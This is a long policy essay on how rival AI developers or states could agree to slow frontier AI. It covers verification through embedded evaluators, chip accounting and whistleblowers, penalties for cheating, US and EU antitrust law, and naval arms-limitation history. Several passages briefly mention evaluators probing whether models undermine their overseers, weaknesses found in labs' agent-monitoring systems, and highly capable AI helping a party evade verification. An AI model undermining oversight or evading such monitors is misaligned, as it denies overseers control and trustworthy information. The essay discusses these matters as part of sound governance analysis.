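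**Exchange rate.** Two companies that give up different things need a common unit for comparing them. If the forecasters are right about Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before using each new model in research causes roughly five times as much delay as a single six-week postponement of pretraining. The choice of unit can also change how far ahead the leader seems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at nine to one in computing, though it is only a few months in research. The terms don't have to be equal. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, which occurs only when the danger is great enough, the leader waits while the follower keeps going at full speed until it catches up.

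**Judge.** Somebody has to decide whether a piece of work improves capabilities, and much safety research improves them too. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capability research. This would make cheating harder but also discourage some useful safety work, so the judge would need discretion to make exceptions.

If an outsider is about to overtake a member, that member will want to leave the contract. But if it can leave overnight, the other members have to stay ready to race. A 60-day notice period, with the limits still in force, would give them time to respond. The contract could also allow a partial exit, in which the members loosen their limits only as far as they need to keep up with the outsider.

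**Resumption.** Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could come out of a pause with better algorithms they had not been allowed to use, and quickly make up much of the lost ground. Limits on computing have the same weakness. In Larsen and Dean's example, an unrestrained company uses 64% of its computing for capability research. Going straight from a 15% limit back to 64% would more than quadruple its research computing in a day. If the limit instead rose by 10 percentage points every three months, the increase would take about a year.

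## How could each side check that the other has stood down?

A vote swapper can never see her partner's ballot. AI developers are easier to check, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and staff who know about it. Suppose developers A and B agree that neither will start a large run for a year. A would want to know that B has not started one, that B is using its chips only for permitted work, such as serving customers, and that B has not moved its research to another site or to a partner.

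### What outsiders can see

A can learn a little without B's help. Satellite images show new data centres, and company accounts give some idea of how much B spends on chips. But a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks. Release dates are also a poor guide, because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

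Outsiders would also struggle to find a site that B had not disclosed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would extend the tracking to smuggled chips and the repair trade. If the rivals were two American companies, a chip count could also cover their partners if cloud providers had to report who was renting large clusters.

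Everything else requires help from B or its staff. The delays in the table are rough guesses, since nobody has tried these checks on a real pacing deal.

| Method | What it could detect | Likely delay | What a rival could learn | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Forbidden runs and research, wherever they have access | Days to months | Only the verdict, unless an evaluator leaks | Pilots exist, but none polices a pacing deal |
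| Counting chips and electricity | A large cluster that is busy when it should be idle | Days to weeks | The size of each site and how heavily B uses it | Proposed |
| Training records that inspectors can test | A run that differs from B's description of it | Weeks | Code and data, unless the test takes place on a sealed cluster | Proposed |
| Whistleblowers | Anything staff know about, including small projects | Days, or never | Little, if reports go only to an auditor | Possible now, with patchy legal protection |

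### Who is inside the companies

Amodei says the key step in verifying any promise to slow down is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

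METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has the widest access of any evaluator. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models. Since then, METR has listed further reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI but none at Google or Meta.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can demand redactions within categories agreed in advance, and decides what falls into them. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and that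 it keeps details of its computing and training private partly for commercial reasons.

Anthropic has already used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details might help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.

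Rival A in a matched stand-down might be content with that, because it needs to know only whether rival B has kept the deal, not how B trains its models. But A would have to take METR's word that B had done so, and METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

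Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the people overseeing them, and publish two reports. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report that it refused.

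The fourth organisation, Transluce, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI will decide whether they get any further access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

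In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such placements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

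The rule about internal-only models would be the most damaging restriction for a pacing deal, because an unreleased model is what a rival would worry about. The OpenAI teams are also studying whether models misbehave, not whether the company has slowed down. METR can examine the training run OpenAI has shown it but can't tell whether there is another. METR's November report on Anthropic came closer to what a deal would need, because METR tried to measure how fast the company's models were improving.

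METR is an obvious candidate for the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed, because it has staff at one company and an agreement with the other. As auditor, it would hold both companies' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March, and that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

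### Bank supervisors

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. The evaluators at OpenAI have to ask for what they want to see and can't order the company to do anything.

Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential. Competing banks can accept this because government agencies examine all of them and can act on what they find. Two AI developers could similarly have one inspector tell each of them only whether the other was keeping the deal.

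Inspectors can fail to get problems fixed even when they have access and legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own conduct and found that its supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if companies give their findings little weight. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

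### Accounting for chips

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into checking that the computing a company declares is what the company claims it is, and checking that the company has no undeclared large-scale computing.

Suppose B has 100,000 chips at one site. In a 30-day month they can supply 72 million chip-hours, and B declares 60 million hours of work for customers. The remaining 12 million hours equal about 16,700 chips running all month, so the inspector needs to know that those chips were idle. Electricity meters help, since a busy chip uses much more power than an idle one. But if the estimate based on the meter readings is off by 5% of the site's capacity, the work of 5,000 chips is still unaccounted for. An error of that size matters because Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months.

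The inspector must also test whether the declared work is what B says it is. For work described as serving customers, the AI Futures Project would have auditors confirm that the customers are real outsiders and that B is not using the results in its own training. For a permitted training run, B would keep the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. The inspector would pick one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check that it produces the next copy. Repeating a hundredth of the run takes about a hundredth of the computing. The test could take place on a small cluster that both companies guard, and only the result would leave the cluster.

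Other proposals include devices that read the traffic between chips and chips that keep a record of their own work. Much of this technology did not exist or had not been seriously tested when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. They expected that a determined cheat could get around it until researchers made substantial progress.

An inspector would also depend on companies' own logs. METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents in March 2026, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI later in the year. Both tests found new weaknesses. These systems are designed to detect misbehaving agents, not breaches of a deal, but their gaps suggest that the companies' records of activity on their own computers are incomplete.

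Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing verification before there is anything to verify, because companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk, but less of one for a limit on research computing, which at least gives an inspector a number to check.

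### Staff who report a breach

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. How well they work, though, depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are to the company.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a month is 92%. If only five know, the chance is 23%, and the first report takes more than four months on average. Whistleblowing should therefore work better against a large training run than against a small research project, particularly if the company picks people it trusts for the small project.

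The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to check how companies divide their computing power, provided the government punished cheating harshly. *An International Agreement* adds that countries would probably sign a strict deal only if concern about AI was widespread, in which case some insiders would be willing to speak up. This is plausible, but the insiders on a secret project may be the people least worried about AI.

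California law has protected some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers since January 2026, but breaking a private pacing deal would not necessarily count as such a danger. The deal should therefore let staff talk to the auditor despite their confidentiality agreements.

### What a delay in detection is worth

Reviews can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. An auditor could presumably alert the other party to a deal faster than METR informed the public.

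Suppose B breaks a year-long deal, and its secret run gains a month on A for every month it continues. If the inspector finds the run after d months, B has gained d months. In the earlier example A was 2.3 months ahead, so a four-month breach would put B 1.7 months ahead.

A could protect itself by signing only if its lead was longer than the likely delay in detecting a breach by B. With a five-month lead, it would still be a month ahead after a four-month breach. B is behind, so it has no such protection if A cheats.

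A penalty can protect both. If B has to stop for four months while A works normally, they return to their original positions. But then B has lost nothing by trying, so the stop must be longer than d. It has to be longer still if the inspector might miss the breach entirely. If the inspector catches a cheat with probability p, and a breach that goes unnoticed lasts for all T months of the deal, cheating stops paying when the penalty is longer than:

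d + T × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose a deal lasts 12 months and breaches take four months to detect. If the inspector catches 90% of cheats, the penalty must be a stop of more than 5.3 months to deter cheating. If the inspector catches only half, the stop must be longer than 16 months, and a company facing that would probably abandon the deal instead. At the 90% catch rate, detecting breaches within one month would reduce the required stop from 5.3 months to 2.3.

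The companies could also each put down a deposit that they would lose if caught cheating, but it would have to be large. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a four-month lead over an otherwise equal rival raises a company's chance of winning the market from 50% to about 58%. If the market were worth $1 trillion, deterring cheating would take a deposit of about $76 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic raised in its record share sale, even if the inspector caught every cheat.

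None of these penalties recovers the time the deal was supposed to gain. If B does four months of forbidden work and A then does four months to catch up, both are four months further along than they agreed to be.

### Progress that needs few chips

Researchers can sometimes discover a better algorithm with small experiments that would hardly show up in a count of computing.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that an inspector who only counted chips could miss a large speed-up in AI development. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times, but it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

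Sceptics can also point out that Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small-scale work outside their scheme. The AI Futures Project accepts that, even during a complete halt to training, human researchers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that highly capable AI could help a side cheat, and that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand such help.

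However, METR, which had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with researchers, did notice the speed-up. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October. The AI Futures Project would use regular tests of internal models to detect such speed-ups, and the government could tighten the limits on computing if models improved faster than expected. AI agents that do research run on chips, so a limit on research computing would slow them too. A new algorithm adds much less to a company's lead until somebody uses it to train a large model, and inspectors have the best chance of seeing that training.

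Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how much progress a small project could make during a pause. Under its square-root rule, a team with 1% of a company's usual research computing works at 10% of the usual speed. Over a year's pause it would gain 1.2 months, which is less than A's lead of 2.3 months. The rule may well be wrong at such small scales, because one very good idea could add far more than 1.2 months of progress.

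On these numbers, small-scale research doesn't defeat a one-year deal to stop large runs, though it would defeat a promise to stop all progress. A longer deal is harder to police, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power a dangerous run needs. If that amount halved every year, a run that takes 8,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters than Baker and colleagues had in mind.

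## Would competition law allow it?

The judges in *Porter v. Bowen* protected vote swaps as political speech, but a bargain between two companies to develop AI more slowly is commerce. Since 1890, section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, has forbidden every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A company may break section 1 if it slows down in return for a rival's promise to do the same, but not if it decides to slow down by itself, because then it has made no agreement.

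### Two tests for an agreement

Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. In most cases they apply the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must show that the agreement does real harm to competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making possible a product neither could offer alone. The plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

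Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement that nearly always do harm, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Under this per se rule, companies can't defend the agreement by explaining why they made it. The Justice Department can also prosecute the companies, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits under the per se rule. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) had restricted how many football games each college could have on television. The Court applied the rule of reason instead, because a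 sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

AI companies could not use the NCAA's argument, since they can sell models without agreeing on anything. But Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may also decline to apply the per se rule to a type of agreement they have little experience with. A pause in research is unusual because it need not reduce what customers can buy today. If a company with 10 units of computing cuts its research from 6 units to 3, it has 3 more units for serving customers, who might pay less for a while but would miss out on better models later. A judge could reasonably see that as a new kind of case, though a company's lawyers could hardly promise that one would.

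### The engineers' safety defence

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be allowed to argue that a pause makes the world safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do inferior work and so endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, reasoning that Congress had already decided that competition produces better goods and services, so a defendant could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

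The case for pacing also rests on the claim that competition tempts companies to cut corners on safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not the companies' customers. The second reason is weak, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the harm is a better argument. It would probably also help if an auditor's tests determined when the companies had to stop.

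### The companies that stopped recruiting from each other

In 2005 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained to Bruce Chizen, the head of the software company Adobe, that Adobe was recruiting Apple's staff. Chizen thought their agreement covered only senior employees. Jobs replied that, in that case, Apple's recruiters would feel free to approach everyone else at Adobe. Chizen then agreed that neither company would solicit any of the other's employees. Over the next two years Apple made similar deals with Google and the film studio Pixar, and Google made them with the chipmaker Intel and the software company Intuit.

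These were matched stand-downs, and they seem to have held well. An engineer who got a call from a recruiter could mention it to his boss, so breaches were easy to notice. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple engineer in 2007, Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and Google fired the recruiter. The companies saved money by not bidding for each other's staff, who lost those offers and the raises they might have won by threatening to leave.

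Some rivals refused to join. Ed Colligan, who ran the phone maker Palm, told Jobs that such a deal was probably illegal. Facebook turned Google down and went on hiring Google engineers. In 2010 Google gave its salaried staff a 10% raise, partly to keep them.

In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, and settled with them the same day. The department considered the agreements illegal per se because the companies did not need them for any joint project. The companies paid no fine but promised not to make such agreements for five years. Lucasfilm, which had a similar agreement with Pixar, settled that December.

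About 64,000 employees then brought a class action. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel offered $324.5 million, which the judge, Lucy Koh, rejected as too low. In 2015 she approved $415 million. With $20 million from the other three companies, this came to less than $7,000 per employee before lawyers' fees. The employees' expert had put their losses at about $3 billion. If he was anywhere near right, the companies saved far more on wages than they paid to settle.

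They might face criminal charges today, because the Justice Department announced in 2016 that it would prosecute agreements not to hire each other's employees as crimes. A pacing deal in which AI developers also promised not to hire each other's researchers would therefore carry a second legal risk.

### Why a credible deal is easy to prove

Rivals can rely more on a stand-down if they commit to clear terms, tell each other when a pause begins, let somebody check compliance, and agree to a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what is in it. The written terms show what the companies agreed, the notices show that they were in touch, and an auditor's reports show that each knew what the other was doing. A penalty clause shows that neither felt free to back out. When Google fired its recruiter, it reassured Apple but also gave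 the employees' lawyers good evidence.

Schmidt asked colleagues to pass on the no-recruiting rules by word of mouth because he didn't want a "paper trail". Two AI developers that kept their agreement secret in this way couldn't use an outside auditor, and a secret training run is much harder to notice than a recruiter's phone call. If one company cheated, the other couldn't sue to collect the cheater's deposit, because courts won't enforce an illegal agreement.

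Even offering a rival a truce can be legally risky. In 2004 Valassis, one of two American companies that printed coupon inserts for newspapers, told analysts on a public call that it would end a price war, but would resume cutting prices if its rival kept going after its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude, though it did not claim that the rival had accepted. Valassis settled in 2006 and promised not to make such offers again.

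Anthropic's six-week delay in November avoided this difficulty because the company asked for nothing in return. An offer to wait longer if its rivals also waited would have looked much more like Valassis's call. Anthropic's June essay had already said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. That statement was less risky than a firm offer because it depended on a means of verification that nobody yet had.

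### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026 four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that subscriptions are worth less if the companies have agreed to improve their models more slowly, and they want an injunction and triple damages.

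The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement in public. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted by supporting it the same day. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

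Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as evidence that they meant to do it anyway. Courts would be wrong to accept the argument about Amodei, because it would teach companies never to ask whether a plan is legal. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, because executives who had been talking for weeks can't easily claim they were only reacting to an essay.

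A court can find that rivals made an agreement even if they held no secret meetings. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge a minimum price. No witness said that the distributors had discussed it with each other. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor went along with the plan knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

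But those distributors had a specific request and carried it out. Amodei's essay gave no speed limit or starting date, and the executives who praised it promised nothing measurable. This vagueness made the September statements nearly useless as a stand-down, but it is probably the companies' best defence. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one. The subscribers must also show that an agreement harmed them or is about to, and they sued only six days after the essay.

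That defence will weaken if the companies get more specific. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable their models may become. If a rival accepted, plaintiffs would have definite terms to point to. *Buist* seems to have had no reported ruling or settlement by early December.

### The request for an exemption

The plaintiffs in *Buist* have no objection to the companies asking for an exemption from antitrust law. In his essay, Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let the companies coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations might let companies compare safety test results, but a matched stand-down needs protection for the promise to stand down.

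"Moat-digging" is the accusation that established companies want to keep newcomers out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made the same accusation at a public event on 15 September. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticises technology companies, told a Senate hearing he would never agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

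There is precedent for Ferguson's view. Cigarette companies, for example, asked for similar protection and then profited when Congress banned their television ads instead. But the two requests are partly substitutes. If a law set the same pace for every large developer, developers would not have to agree on one, and would need an exemption only for whatever the law left them to settle. Lawmakers could also spare newcomers by applying the limit only to the largest training runs.

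In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically mixed group of antitrust specialists about an exemption. Most also opposed one but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the engineers' case might stop the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

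The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have not replaced them. Felstead reports that they have since opened a public inquiry into the matter, and that several responses ask for protection for safety work. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published guidance on pauses, and Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption.

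### What the companies could do lawfully

| Route | Could the federal agencies sue? | Could customers or states sue? | Would a rival have to keep its side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company slows down alone | Only if they can show an agreement | Only if they can show an agreement | No |
| Business review letter | Unlikely while the letter stands | Yes | Yes, under a contract |
| Common auditor | Yes, with a harder case | Yes, with a harder case | Partly |
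| Standards body | Yes, probably under the rule of reason | Yes, probably under the rule of reason | Only if it adopts the standard |
| Legal duty to slow down | No | No, for what the law requires | Yes |

A company may decide on its own to slow down in response to a rival. If Anthropic delays a model, OpenAI can delay one too, and either can speed up again at any time. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal as long as nobody has agreed to anything. Public reports from embedded evaluators could help each company see what the other was doing. This is the safest route legally, but it gives a worried rival the least assurance.

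Companies can ask the Justice Department for a **business review letter**, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. The process is often slow, though during the pandemic in 2020 the department promised to answer some requests within a week. State attorneys general and customers can still sue despite the letter. Companies need the letter itself, because informal approval from officials does not protect them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to prop up petrol prices by showing that government employees had known about it and let it go on.

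**A common auditor.** Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor would sign a separate contract with each company. Felstead thinks companies could defend this arrangement more easily than a direct agreement. However, developer B would still have to stop work because developer A's model had failed a test, and after *Interstate Circuit* a court might well find an agreement between the developers despite the separate contracts. The auditor could avoid this by pausing each company only when that company's own models failed, but A would then lose the assurance that B would stop when A did, which a matched stand-down is meant to provide.

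**A standards body.** Courts usually judge industry standards under the rule of reason, and a 2004 law guarantees this for the bodies that write them, though not for the companies that take part. Members can abuse the process. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, brought about 230 people to a meeting of a fire-safety association to vote against plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that antitrust law applied to what one of the steel makers had done, and that company had to pay damages to a plastics company. A standard for how to test a model would be fairly easy to defend. A standard that limited how fast companies could improve their models would look like a limit on output, even if it were presented as a technical rule.

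If Congress ordered developers to stop when their models reached a dangerous level of capability, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely to happen soon. A statutory exemption would protect a voluntary deal, but only as far as its wording went, and it would have to cover both state and federal antitrust laws.

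In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He has a point about work such as testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models without either having to promise to slow development. An agreement to limit the pace of development is much harder to fit within the existing legal routes.

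### The European Union

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including agreements to limit technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. The companies had the technology to do better than the law required but agreed not to use it fully. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. It was the first time the Commission had punished rivals for colluding only on technical development.

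Article 101 also has an exception for agreements that bring wider benefits, as long as they restrict no more than they need to, leave some competition and give consumers a fair share of the gains. In 1999 the Commission used it to approve a deal in which makers of washing machines stopped selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines. This is an encouraging precedent for a pause, because rivals agreed to withdraw products and a regulator counted benefits to people who weren't buying them. But the buyers also gained, because lower electricity bills would cover the extra cost within about three years at most. The Commission's current guidelines still expect an agreement to leave customers in the affected market no worse off overall. Subscribers to an AI service might find it hard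 to see how a pause had benefited them.

### Who pays for the restraint

A pair between legislators harms no one else, but when companies cancel equal amounts of development, their customers get worse products than they would have had. Patients might wait longer for a drug that a better model would have helped to find. The companies that make the agreement also save money, as the technology companies did when they stopped bidding for each other's engineers, so a court has good reason to be wary of it.

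But many of the people who would gain from a pause aren't customers. Suppose two companies with 100 million customers delay a better model by six months, and the model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each customer. The customers lose $3 billion. Suppose the delay also reduces the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion by one in 10,000, which is worth $10 billion. If the disaster would harm the world's 8 billion people equally, the customers' share of that benefit is only $125 million. A judge would therefore forbid the deal unless they also counted the benefit to everyone else.

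On these numbers, a rule that ignores outsiders gives the wrong answer. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on the one-in-10,000 figure, which nobody knows how to measure. If the true figure were one in a million, the benefit to the whole world would be $100 million and the deal would be bad. The companies would have a reason to exaggerate the risk, and they would also have most of the evidence about it.

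The plaintiffs in *Buist* add that competition can make AI safer, because each company has to answer for its own conduct and can't use a joint standard as an excuse. The European carmakers' agreement supports their argument, since it held back technology that would have reduced pollution. Competition works less well as a safeguard when customers can't tell which model is safer, or when the harm would mostly fall on other people, because a company that takes extra care then bears the full cost and gets little in return.

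Judges are badly placed to decide whether rival companies may agree to slow down, because they would be guessing at the odds of a disaster in a lawsuit between a few companies and their subscribers. A legislature can hear from other people too, and can require the companies to publish what they know about the risk before it allows such an agreement.

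## Could rival states make such a deal?

Competition law would not stop two governments from agreeing to slow AI down, but no court could enforce the agreement. Each government would have to rely on its own ability to monitor the other and respond if the other broke the agreement. Rival states have tried several matched stand-downs in weapons under these conditions.

### Churchill's naval holiday

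In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, told the House of Commons that he expected Germany to start three capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in 1913, and Britain to start five in response. He suggested that both countries take a holiday for the year and start none. In October 1913 he made a similar offer for the following year, under which Germany would delay two planned ships by twelve months and Britain would delay four.

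The exchange rate was fair to Germany. Suppose Britain had 32 capital ships and Germany 20, the ratio of 16 to 10 that Churchill wanted to keep. If Britain then added five ships and Germany three, they would have 37 and 23. The ratio would hardly change, but Britain's lead would grow from 12 ships to 14. Unless Germany hoped to catch up, it therefore had nothing to lose from the holiday by either measure.

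Germany refused anyway. Kaiser Wilhelm II sent word that only allies could make such an arrangement. German officials objected that a year without orders would put shipyard workers out of work, and that the yards would then have to build the postponed ships on top of the next year's. German law also fixed the building programme years ahead. France and Russia, which were outside the deal, would have gone on arming. Admiral Tirpitz had built the fleet to challenge British superiority, and a holiday would have preserved that superiority.

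Churchill's proposal for a naval holiday included no inspections. A battleship spent many months on a slipway where foreign naval attachés could see it, but a navy could order guns and armour early without anyone noticing. In 1909 Britain had ordered eight capital ships largely because of an exaggerated fear that Germany was secretly building ahead of schedule. The two governments never negotiated formally over the holiday, and they were at war by August 1914.

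### Five, five and three

After the war, the United States, Britain and Japan began another naval race. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that the three countries scrap more than 60 capital ships, including many still under construction. The treaty they signed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy joined with 175,000 tons each. All five agreed not to start new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

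Japan had wanted 70% of American strength. It accepted 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. The Americans also had an advantage in the bargaining because their codebreakers had read a telegram in which Tokyo allowed its delegates to settle for 60%.

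The countries argued about the baseline too. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the battleship *Mutsu*, which he counted as unfinished, but Japan insisted it was finished and kept it. In return, the United States completed two battleships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain built two new ones.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that the treaty named the ships to be scrapped, and that its members exchanged inventories and promised to notify one another when they replaced a ship. The treaty had no inspectors. Nobody could easily hide a battleship, so the limits on numbers held, but weight was harder to judge from outside, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.

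The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a country could have. By about 1930 Britain, Japan and the United States had each built or ordered a dozen or more large cruisers, most of them close to the size limit. A conference in 1927 failed to cap their number, and another succeeded in 1930. A cruiser cost much less than a battleship, so the navies still saved money, but the treaty had shifted part of the race to cruisers. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

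### Nearly three years without a test

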